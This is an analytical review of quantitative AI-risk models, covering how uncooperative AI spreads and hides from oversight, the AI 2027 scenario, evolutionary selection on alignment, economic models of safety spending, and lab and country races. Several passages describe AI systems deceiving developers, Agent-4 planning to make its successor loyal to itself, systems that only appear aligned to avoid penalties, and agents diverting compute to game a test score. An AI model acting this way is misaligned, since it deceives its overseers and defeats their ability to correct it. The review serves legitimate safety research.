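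The observed rate of misbehaviour rises much less than the true rate, so a developer watching only the observed rate would notice misbehaviour getting worse but underestimate how much. At the start, developers see a rate of 2.5 percent when the true rate is 5 percent. At the plateau, they would see about 8 percent when the true rate would be 25 percent.

The crossing at 10 percent is more informative than the plateau because EleutherAI designed the equations for a world in which cooperative AI greatly outnumbers uncooperative AI. If uncooperative AI made up a quarter of the labour, it might attack cooperative AI directly, or there might be too little cooperative AI to correct it. The simulation leaves out both possibilities, as well as the chance that developers would respond to such a large problem by spending far more on safety.

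### Why nothing special happens at equal labour

The point where AI labour equals human labour has no special role in this model. Human labour enters the equations only through q_h, which falls smoothly from 5 to 1, where the two are equal, and then towards 0. No process starts or stops when q_h passes 1, and the uncooperative share at that point is still only about 6 percent.

The processes that decide the outcome are already running before the handover to AI and continue long after it. Changing only the human inputs, such as how careful human developers are, does not alter the long-run share of AI work that stays cooperative, because human labour eventually has almost no weight. EleutherAI therefore argues against a policy of getting safely to some handover date. Developers would instead need AI systems that keep correcting each other throughout the transition.

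The advice is sensible, but it depends on change being smooth, which is largely an assumption. Equations with smooth terms and constant rates cannot produce a sudden break. In reality, a lab might hand over many decisions in a single month, or a new training method might change how often development goes wrong.

### A sudden jump in leakage

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, contains a break of this kind. In it, AI systems at a fictional company, OpenBrain, help build their successors. Agent-2 is mostly aligned. Agent-3 tells its developers what they want to hear and is honest only where its answers can be checked during training, but it does not work against them. Agent-4 knows that its goals differ from the company's and plans to make the next system loyal to itself.

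EleutherAI argues that Agent-4 meets both parts of its definition of uncooperative. In its model of the scenario, the uncooperative share reaches about 25 percent by the end of Agent-3's period, when AI labour is ten times human labour. Leakage then jumps to 0.9, meaning that nine tenths of what cooperative AI tries to build would turn out uncooperative before any correction. By the time AI labour is 100 times human labour, nearly all of it is uncooperative.

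In the simulation, a sudden rise in misbehaviour is noticeable even if developers see only a small share of it. Suppose they see 10 percent of misbehaviour and the true rate rises from 5 to 50 percent. The observed rate then rises tenfold, from 0.5 to 5 percent. Uncooperative AI needs time to weaken oversight, so observed misbehaviour rises before it falls.

EleutherAI also simulates a gradual path to the same result. In that world, leakage is constant at 0.47, almost 40 percent of AI labour is already uncooperative, and developers see only 7 percent of the misbehaviour. They would observe a rate of about 2.5 percent today, the same as in the world with the jump, and would never get a clear warning. EleutherAI considers such poor visibility implausible and includes the case only to illustrate the difference.

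*AI 2027* also describes warning signs before Agent-4 has taken control. OpenBrain's safety team reports them, but the company's leaders consider the evidence circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A visible rise in misbehaviour helps only if someone acts on it, and EleutherAI's model doesn't include anyone who could act.

The main disagreement is about leakage, which stays constant in EleutherAI's simulations. In its reading of *AI 2027*, leakage rises abruptly with Agent-4 and later falls just as sharply if the company slows down and develops its systems more carefully. EleutherAI thinks leakage probably changes too little in its model and too much in the scenario.

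There is a good argument that leakage should rise with capability. More capable AI will pursue broader goals, which conflict more often with other things people want. An AI that has to do well on a set of tests has little reason to break rules, but one that has to win customers may have reason to mislead them or skip a safety check. EleutherAI replies that its leakage estimate comes partly from tests with conflicting incentives, and otherwise relies on a general preference for assuming constant rates. That preference is a weak reason to hold leakage constant when AI labour grows more than fiftyfold before the path reaches 10 percent.

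The contrast with *AI 2027* is also less sharp than the jump suggests. In the scenario, Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3, and its goals drift gradually during a long period of training that rewards success at difficult tasks. The change looks sudden partly because the scenario divides a continuous process into named systems. Leakage that rises over several months might describe it better than a single step.

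EleutherAI also estimates that recovery with leakage at 0.9 would require developers to become about 30 times as productive at finding and fixing misbehaviour, which would hold the uncooperative share just above 10 percent. It reads the scenario's ending in which OpenBrain slows down as implying a tenfold slowdown and a tenfold increase in safety effort. The slowdown gives developers ten times as long for each doubling of AI labour. If safety progress grows with the square root of effort, the extra effort makes them another √10 ≈ 3.2 times as productive, for a total of about 32.

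EleutherAI had to guess most of the inputs from a work of fiction, which makes the striking match with 30 less dependable. It notes that leakage of 0.8 or 0.99 would fit the story equally well but give very different answers. The finding that the safety effort needed depends heavily on leakage is more dependable, though nobody can yet measure leakage well.

### Alignment under natural selection

EleutherAI gives every member of the uncooperative pool the same rate of reproduction, but real systems would differ. Suppose half of the pool reproduces at a rate of 0.8 and half at 1.2, for an average of 1. In the next generation, the faster group makes up 60 percent of the pool, so the average rises to 1.04. It rises to 1.08 one generation later, even though no individual system has changed.

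The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will favour uncooperative AI, while EleutherAI treats the question as open. Lo and Zhao (2026) examine the question in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, using a model from evolutionary biology in which alignment is a trait that AI systems inherit.

Each AI system in the model either spends some of its resources on helping people or spends everything on producing more copies of itself. The alignment level is the share of systems that help. Systems that don't help therefore multiply faster in normal times. But systems that share a design and infrastructure can fail together, for example in a power shortage. People then decide which ones to restore, and they prefer those that have helped them, so aligned systems are more likely to recover.

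When people do nothing for AI except restore it, selection favours the aligned share

f = p/c − (1 − p) · (1 − s + a) / (2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative.

- p is the chance of a shared failure in one cycle of training and deployment.
- c is the fraction of its offspring that a system gives up by helping.
- s is how accurately people direct their help to aligned systems. At 0.5 they choose at random.
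- a is the ability of AI to recover by itself, relative to people's ability to restore it.

The table shows the result for a failure chance of 2 percent and a cost of 10 percent.

| Accuracy of human help | AI's own ability to recover | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 20% |
| 95% | none | 15% |
| 95% | one tenth of people's | 4% |
| 95% | one fifth of people's | 0% |
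| 85% | none | 0% |

Alignment disappears long before AI can recover as well without human help as with it. It can also disappear without any technical progress, because a growing AI population has to share a limited amount of human help. People may also undermine alignment. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort but benefits everyone, so each person has a reason to leave it to others.

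Lo and Zhao's model has a two-way link that EleutherAI's lacks. Aligned AI helps the human population grow, and a larger population can restore more AI systems, which makes alignment more valuable to those systems. The same loop can also run downwards. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in their random failures, alignment reached the level needed for lasting human growth within ten human generations in 52 percent. If AI cannot recover by itself, however, a shrinking human population also shrinks the AI population, which gives people a chance to recover.

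The two models also differ in how correction works. In EleutherAI's model, more correction always lowers the uncooperative share. In Lo and Zhao's model, people penalise selfish systems by limiting how many copies those systems produce, but they sometimes penalise an aligned system by mistake. Very harsh penalties then favour systems that only appear aligned, because these avoid the penalties. In their example, real alignment wins only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of a system's copies.

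Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions because most inputs are hard to estimate. Their model has no research loop and usually assumes that AI adopts the favoured level of alignment at once. When they simulated the adjustment after human control ends, AI populations typically took between 600 and 2,200 training cycles, or 12 to 45 human generations, to get close to that level. EleutherAI's central path crosses the 10 percent line in about the time of five major model releases. At those speeds, leakage and correction would largely determine how cooperative AI is before this kind of selection had much effect.

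## Safety spending as an economic choice in growth models

In Gan's and EleutherAI's models, a regulator or the user sets how much effort goes into safety. Economists also ask how much income people would want to give up for safety, which depends on how much they value staying alive compared with becoming richer.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how much risk society should accept from an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. In a simple version of his model, society runs the AI for a number of years and then switches it off, after which consumption stays constant.

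Suppose each year of running the AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. One more year raises consumption by 10 percent in every later year, but it also puts 1 percent of all later life at risk. Running the AI for another year is therefore worthwhile if a year of life is worth less than 0.10 / 0.01 = 10 years of consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that a year of life in the United States was worth about five years of consumption in 2019. By that estimate, society should start the AI.

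As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and when it is worth 10, they should stop. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and when γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption, relative to today | Probability of extinction |
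|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 148 times | 39% |
| 1.5 | 11 | 2.9 times | 10% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.8 times | 6% |

When γ is above 1, consumption can raise well-being only up to a limit. In the last row of the table, even unlimited consumption would make life only 20 percent better than it is today, so no one should accept more than a one-in-six risk of death to get it.

The benefit of longer lives doesn't have this ceiling. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years and people valued all years equally, they could accept a risk of up to 50 percent even if consumption didn't rise. Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

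### How much to spend on reducing the risk

The 2024 model takes the danger as given. The 2025 paper assumes that society will develop AI anyway and asks how much it should spend to make it safer. Society chooses its safety spending x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V, with c + x = y

- y is income, which the model takes as given, and c is what remains for consumption.
- u(c) is the well-being that consumption provides.
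- δ(x) is the risk of extinction, which falls as spending rises. It strikes once, at the end of a period of about ten years.
- V is the value of life after that period, and β discounts it because it lies in the future.

At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good in reducing risk as it would have done as consumption:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

Jones rewrites this condition in terms of s, the share of income that goes to safety:

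s / (1 − s) = (elasticity of risk with respect to spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life, in years of consumption)

US agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars, or 180 years of average consumption. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8 percent.

The elasticity depends on an effectiveness parameter, ξ. This is the fraction of the removable risk that society would eliminate by spending an entire year's GDP on safety. If it spends n years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

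δ = δ₀ · (1 − φ + φ · (1 − ξ)^n)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending and φ is the share of it that money can remove. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, and φ and ξ are both one half. The first year's worth of GDP cuts the risk to 0.75 percent and the second to 0.625 percent, but no amount of money brings it below 0.5 percent. Gan's safety knowledge also removes a constant fraction of the danger with each step, but without such a floor.

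At the baseline values, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. When the values are varied, optimal spending is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

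The baseline result seems inconsistent with the paper's own inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years uses 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. With average consumption of 56,000 dollars, this costs each person about 88,000 dollars, but at 10 million dollars per life, the reduction in risk is worth only about 33,000 dollars.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the January 2025 version. The equations measure spending as a share of ten years' income but express the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should. With matching units, the best level of spending would be zero at the baseline and in most of the simulations.

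Under the corrected equations, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, and a 10 percent risk again justifies spending 15.8 percent of GDP. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' average estimates of the risk exceeded 10 percent. The economic case for heavy spending is therefore sound for people who accept such estimates, but much weaker at the 1 percent risk that Jones uses to make it.

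### Growth as a source of safety

Income in Jones's model changes independently of safety, but a richer society may also want more safety because its members gain less from extra consumption and have better lives to lose. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), standard growth models imply that societies increasingly prioritize safety over growth as they get richer.

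Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this effect to strengthen their argument that faster growth can lower the total risk of catastrophe. Besides shortening the dangerous periods, faster growth brings forward the day when people are rich enough to pay for safety. Their model has two equations:

consumption = A · x

hazard = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

A is the level of technology, which equals the most people could consume. People consume a share x of it and give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a profitable but risky product. δ̄ is a constant. In the main example, α = 1 and β = 2, so doubling A doubles the hazard, while halving x cuts it to a quarter.

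If technology doubles and people halve x to keep their old standard of living, the hazard changes by a factor of 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, so they are half as likely to die. In practice they would split the gain between higher consumption and lower risk. With γ = 1.5, each doubling of technology in the long run raises consumption by 32 percent and lowers the hazard by 13 percent.

A poor society in this model spends nothing on safety, so its hazard rises with technology until the society is rich enough to start paying for safety. The hazard later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the example simulation, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, peaks around 2050 and then declines, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points because people skip ten years of danger.

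A higher γ is a reason to stop AI sooner in Jones's 2024 model, but it makes growth safer in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. The results differ because stopping AI ends the danger in Jones's model, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that existing technology, such as nuclear weapons, is already dangerous. In their model, a permanent halt to progress would keep the hazard constant, and any constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe.

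### What the argument for faster growth needs

The argument depends on four conditions:

- **Extra consumption must lose value quickly.** If γ is 1 or less, the hazard never falls fast enough, and catastrophe is certain in the long run at any speed of growth.
- **Safety must be affordable.** Each advance in technology has to let people reduce the hazard without becoming poorer, which requires β to be larger than α.
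- **Progress must be balanced.** Technologies that reduce danger have to speed up along with those that create it.
- **Policy must respond to wealth.** The model assumes a planner who always buys the best amount of safety.

AI may fail the third condition. In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft cited AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that extra computing power and many people working in parallel help unsafe AI more than safe AI. If that is right, faster growth in general would favour unsafe AI.

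The fourth condition is also doubtful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite work arguing that governments' actual response to such risks is far from optimal. Their simulated society also takes decades to become more cautious, while the whole takeoff in Gan's scenario lasts 18 months, which leaves little time for new wealth to change policy.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the link between wealth and risk. According to a forum *Summary* of his work, the 2020 version of the model assumed that consumption drives risk, but technological growth plausibly drives the most worrying risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model answers this criticism because its hazard depends directly on technology.

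#### Danger from progress itself

The argument is weaker for step hazard. Suppose this hazard grows with the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. If ζ is 1, as in Gan's model, speed does not affect the total hazard. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles it.

A good planner can change this result by buying more safety while progress is fast. Once society has begun to pay for safety, a brief acceleration in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model lowers total risk as long as

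ζ < 1 + β / (γ − 1)

When β and γ are both 2, the limit is 3. If ζ is also 2, doubling the speed lowers the risk of that stretch of progress by about 21 percent. Without the extra safety spending, the risk would double.

This favourable result depends on what kind of safety measure people buy. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against many biological experiments at once, so it costs no more when they happen together. But every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their equation exaggerates the savings from shared measures like monitoring.

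If all danger came from new advances, a complete halt would be the safest choice. The safest growth rate is above zero only if existing technology also poses some danger (passage from the December 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). This is an argument against permanently stopping all technological progress, but it gives much less reason to oppose a temporary pause in one dangerous technology, particularly if safety research continues.

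### One-off and mounting risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a world in which AI makes the important decisions, so people may no longer be able to buy more safety as they get richer. Their paper concerns transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than people. It divides the future at four points:

- Transformative AI arrives, with probability p₁.
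- It takes over society's main decisions, with probability p₂.
- Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, with probability p₃.
- If its goals are good at first, it is still unable to correct them when circumstances change, with probability p₄.

The probability of extinction or permanent loss of human control is

p(doom) = p₁ · p₂ · (p₃ + (1 − p₃) · p₄)

If each probability is 50 percent, the result is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19 percent. The other branches lead to slow growth without transformative AI, somewhat faster growth with AI under human control, or great wealth under an AI that is both well-meaning and correctable. Growiec and Prettner expect the greatest wealth only after a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold back the economy.

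They describe five ways an AI takeover could go wrong. The AI may not care about people at all. Its goal may leave out something people need, such as fresh water, or include something that kills them. It may stop working after people have come to depend on it. Or the side effects of growth may build up until they become deadly.

The last of these is a *mounting* risk, which rises as the economy grows. A *one-off* risk, as in Jones's models, strikes at most once. The table shows the highest risk a planner would accept in exchange for growth of 30 percent a year instead of 1.75 percent, with future well-being discounted at 3 percent a year.

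| Kind of danger | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off risk at the takeover | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Certain extinction at a later date | after 42 years | after 196 years | after 379 years |
| Mounting risk that levels off, maximum hazard per year | 1.7% | 0.009% | 0.00004% |

If the mounting risk never levels off, a planner with γ = 1.5 would not build the AI at all.

A planner who cares more about the future usually accepts more one-off risk, because the survivors enjoy the wealth forever, but accepts less mounting risk, because most of that danger lies in the future.

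Alignment also affects the argument for faster growth when risk is rising. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, society becomes safer because someone notices the danger and pays to reduce it. An AI that fixed its goals before anyone knew about the danger would not pay to reduce it, so economic growth would only increase the danger.

The very small numbers in the table depend on how the model values life. The published results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with about five in the estimate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use. With a value of five, the same equations give an acceptable one-off risk of 18 percent instead of 0.28 percent. A higher γ still calls for more caution, but the model no longer implies that AI must be almost perfectly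 safe.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with γ = 1, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent risk of extinction at the takeover. In an economy growing at 30 percent a year, that loss sets people back by only about seven years. People would accept such a large loss because the model assumes that this growth never ends. At today's growth rates, they would give up far less.

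### When markets restrain misaligned AI

In the models so far, a planner decides how much to spend on safety. Companies have weaker reasons to pay for it, because they would bear only part of the harm. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, examines what happens without such a policy. Each company in the model gives computing capacity to an AI agent, which uses some for useful work and diverts the rest to a task of its own. The agent values the company's profit, but also a score that the owner does not care about, such as passing a test without writing software that works. It diverts capacity until

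m · (profit from one more unit of useful work) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

- b is the diverted capacity, and b₀ is a constant.
- ψ is the weight the agent puts on its own score. Each further unit of diversion adds less to the score.
- m is the share of profit that companies expect to keep after possible disasters.

Market prices discourage AI agents from diverting capacity away from useful work. If agents everywhere divert more, companies have less useful AI for people to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to useful work, since they also value profit.

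The danger to society has the opposite effect. More diversion raises the probability of a disaster that destroys output across the economy, which lowers m and makes useful work less attractive. The agent's score is unaffected, because the agent gets credit for passing a test even if a disaster later ruins the company.

Extra capacity raises output and wages, which weakens the restraint, but agents also divert some of the new capacity. In one of Pinter's examples, agents initially divert about 3 percent of capacity. By the model's equations, they would divert about 10 percent of a small addition if the risk of disaster stayed the same, and about 23 percent once the risk changes in response.

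#### Two outcomes from the same AI

Market incentives limit diversion when wages and scarcity have a stronger effect than disaster risk. Pinter measures this with a feedback gain, Γ. A small rise in diversion dies out if Γ is below 1, but if Γ is above 1, the rise reinforces itself until useful AI becomes so scarce that profits pull the agents back.

The same economy can therefore settle in two states. In the example, diversion can be stable at 3 percent, with a 14 percent chance of disaster, or at 87 percent, with a 99 percent chance. The AI agents have the same goals and capacity in both states, but in the second they divert heavily because they expect others to do so, which makes honest work hardly worth doing.

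The weight ψ determines which states are possible. In the example:

- Below about 0.017, agents divert nothing, even though their goals are misaligned.
- Between 0.017 and 0.027, both a low-diversion and a high-diversion state are possible.
- Above 0.027, only the high-diversion state remains.

A small change in the agents' goals could thus cause a large jump in diversion, unlike in EleutherAI's central path, where the uncooperative share rises smoothly. Returning ψ to its old value might not reverse the jump, since the high-diversion state would still be possible.

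#### Too much capacity, or too little

Owners who decide how much AI capacity to install ignore its effects on wages and on the risk to everyone else. In Pinter's one-sector example they install 1 unit, while the best amount for people is 0.86. A small coordinated cut would help as long as Γ is below 1.

The result can reverse in an economy with two industries. Suppose a final product requires both software and devices, and device makers add AI capacity. They produce more devices, which makes software scarcer and more valuable, so the AI agents in software companies do more useful work. In Pinter's example, this reduces total diversion, and the market installs too little AI capacity in one of the industries. A tax on chips could therefore help or harm, depending on which industry pays it.

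In an extension of the model, companies can spend on safety by paying to verify what their agents do. When all of them verify more, useful work increases and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the gain. Moving some money from AI capacity to verification works better, because it can reduce diversion without sacrificing useful production.

Pinter also asked several leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers imply a single state with relatively little diversion. This is weak evidence, since the answers are guesses by the kind of system whose behaviour is in question.

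For wages to limit diversion, the economy must also need human workers. If AI did all the work, as it eventually does in GATE, there would be no wages to fall when agents diverted capacity. Scarcity would still limit diversion by making useful AI more valuable, but the limit from wages would disappear just as AI became most powerful.

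## Rivals, incidents and regulation as feedbacks on development

The models that track safety research or cooperative AI include only one developer, so no rival can overtake it when it slows down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country to the takeoff model of the earlier papers. Both countries are working towards TED-AI, and a catastrophe in either one is a catastrophe for both.

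### A follower that learns from the leader

The leading country obeys the same equations as Gan's single lab. The follower's capability, F_B, rises at the pace

dF_B/dt = own research + δ · (F − F_B)

- Own research speeds up as the follower gets more compute and better AI.
- F − F_B is the capability gap between the two countries.
- δ is the rate of diffusion, the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. It is 10.6 percent in the main scenario.

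Suppose the follower is 30 points behind, gains 1 point a month from its own research and closes 13 percent of the remaining gap by learning. It starts at 1 + 3.9 = 4.9 points a month, which would cover 30 points in about six months. But if the leader halts, there is less left to copy as the gap narrows. At a gap of 10 points, the follower gains only 2.3 points a month. Catching up takes

ln(1 + δ · gap / own research) / δ = ln(4.9) / 0.13 ≈ 12 months.

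Gan's main scenario assumes that the follower is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. Both numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan infers from them that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. With constant speeds, the same calculation gives 94 percent for a lag of four months and 58 percent for eight, so the inferred share depends heavily on the lag, which nobody knows precisely.

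If diffusion is this important, a leader that slows down also slows its rival. The AI Futures Project makes this argument about China, whose companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. In the main scenario, the leader can stay ahead until TED-AI by using only 0.85 percent of its compute for capability research, although the follower has almost caught up by then.

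### Rules that lower one country's risk and raise the world's

When a foreign follower is racing, two of the domestic rules from Gan's earlier work raise the global risk of catastrophe, even though they lower the leader's own risk. These are the ceiling on the monthly hazard and the rule that AI research may use only older models. The parts in the table may not add up exactly because of rounding.

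| Rule in the leading country | Global probability of catastrophe | Part from the leader | Part from the follower | Global probability if danger lasts until both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full speed) | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Ceiling on the monthly hazard | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Research with older models only | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Fixed shares: 5% capability research, 25% safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
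| 12-month pause at the start, with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

The two harmful rules slow the leader late, when its systems are already dangerous. The follower then catches up, and for months the world has two sets of systems close to TED-AI instead of one. The follower is also less careful, since its safety knowledge grows half as fast. Fixed shares spread the delay over the whole takeoff period, so less of it falls in the dangerous months.

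The claim that these rules raise global risk depends on the assumption that the winner of the race can make the loser safe. In the main scenario, the first country to reach TED-AI ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI defensively. Full speed then has a large advantage because it stops the follower's project early. In the last column, the danger continues until both countries have finished, so the ceiling is no worse than full speed and the rule about older models is slightly better.

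### Why a mutual pause weakens with time

If both countries pause, neither falls behind. A 12-month mutual pause with safety research gives a global probability of 27 percent, only slightly better than the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. But the leader can't pause alone for longer than 12 months without losing its lead, while a mutual pause can last longer. The probability falls to 7 percent with a 24-month mutual pause and to 2.3 percent with a 36-month one. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, however, the probability with a 24-month mutual pause is still 79 percent.

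Either country could cheat by restarting its research in secret. In Gan's scenario, the visible gap between the countries stays the same throughout the pause, but both keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later runs faster. If the leader's research stayed paused, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, but only 5.7 months if it cheated after two years.

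Gan uses a simple game to work out when this makes an agreement fail. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, and 1.0 if both race. If a country is caught cheating, both race.

- **Deterrence.** Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of getting caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 32 percent. The less time there is to catch a cheat, the more intensive the monitoring has to be.
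- **Consent.** Compliance is worth 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months of the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8 of a planned 36. With only 4.2 months left, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating country could catch up, so the example ends before cooperation breaks down. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

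Other terms also affect how long cooperation lasts. If a country needs two months to restart its research after discovering a breach, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5. In this model, the catch-up time shortens because compute grows, so a treaty that also stopped the two countries from adding chips would remove the problem.

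Closely matched rivals have less time to react. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so at the baseline cost there would be no agreement. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, would have to hold for 60 months.

The direction of these results is more reliable than the dates. Gan chose the payoffs as illustrations, and they imply much less danger than the takeoff simulation does. With the simulation's risks, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but monitoring becomes too expensive at month 10.4, so cooperation is possible for only about four months. The game also treats a temporary lead as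 decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach TED-AI first.

### Laboratories that share one hazard

Competition inside a country creates a similar problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research. One lab will win a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a lab's chances of winning it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

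A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

- N is the number of labs, here 3.
- r is the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month. The lab multiplies it by 3 because it bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates.
- κ sets how much a head start helps. At the fitted value of 0.075, a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.
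- π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain, set at one half.

The sum is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule that binds all three labs, a reduction of only 0.25 percent would justify the delay, because slowing down together would not change any lab's chance of the prize and the rule would include the whole hazard.

| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
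|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction only 27 percent as large as the one under the common rule.

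More safety work also achieves less while labs are free to race. If every lab had to use 25 percent of its compute for safety, the labs would raise capability research to 75 percent, and the probability would fall only to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model the race continues.

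Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and chose κ, the strength of the prize, to produce that result, so κ is not a measured value. The benefit of a common rule also depends on the danger. If full speed carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The rule maximises the labs' own expected payoff, so it ignores what customers lose during a takeoff period of almost six years.

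Publishing every discovery at once would slow the labs as much as the common rule, because no lab could get ahead. But the discoveries would also reach foreign rivals, which the two-country model represents as faster diffusion. The common rule also conflicts with foreign competition, because with a rule of 0.06 percent the foreign follower would overtake after about 13.6 months. If the labs must stay ahead of the follower and keep their usual safety share, the best common rule is 2.5 percent, and the global probability of catastrophe is 57 percent.

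### From harm to regulation

Gan's rules come from outside the model, whatever happens in the simulation. A 2026 system dynamics model of AI governance makes regulation respond to events. It uses the same method as World3, and its main loop has four steps:

1. AI capability grows, and each advance makes the next one easier and attracts investment.
2. More capable AI causes harm now and raises the risk of losing control later.
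3. Harm and risk build up public grievance against AI.
4. Grievance leads to regulation, which limits the growth of capability.

Activists speed up the regulatory response to harm, and companies with money at stake obstruct it. The effect of an incident weakens or slows at every step, since people have to hear of it, care about it and press politicians, who then have to act. The model's builders therefore think that modest transparency laws could matter a good deal if they help governments respond faster to later incidents. The effect can also grow, as when the public reacts more strongly than the incident alone would justify or a politician acts before voters demand it.

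A smaller model by the same builders shows when such a loop can stop growth. In it, capacity feeds on itself and a limiter responds to the gap between the two. Whether growth stops depends on the ratio of the limiter's response rate to the rate at which capacity accelerates.

Suppose capacity starts at 100 and the limiter at 0. In each step, capacity grows by 20 percent of the gap between them. The limiter grows by 10, 20 or 30 percent of the gap, so the ratio of limiter growth to capacity growth is 0.5, 1 or 1.5. These rules reproduce the behaviour that the builders report.

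| Ratio | Capacity after 10 steps | After 20 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no limiter) | 619 | 3,834 | Grows exponentially |
| 0.5 | 419 | 1,246 | Grows exponentially, but more slowly |
| 1 | 300 | 500 | Grows by 20 every step |
| 1.5 | 230 | 276 | Levels off at 300 |

If the ratio is below 1, the gap widens and regulation never catches up, however much of it there is. If the ratio is exactly 1, the gap stays at 100. If the ratio is above 1, the gap closes and growth stops.

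A ratio above 1 doesn't guarantee safety, because capacity may level off too late. If regulators in the last row begin five steps late, capacity has already reached 249 by the time they act, and it levels off at about 750 instead of 300. A government could respond strongly enough to stop AI development eventually, but too late to keep it below a dangerous level.

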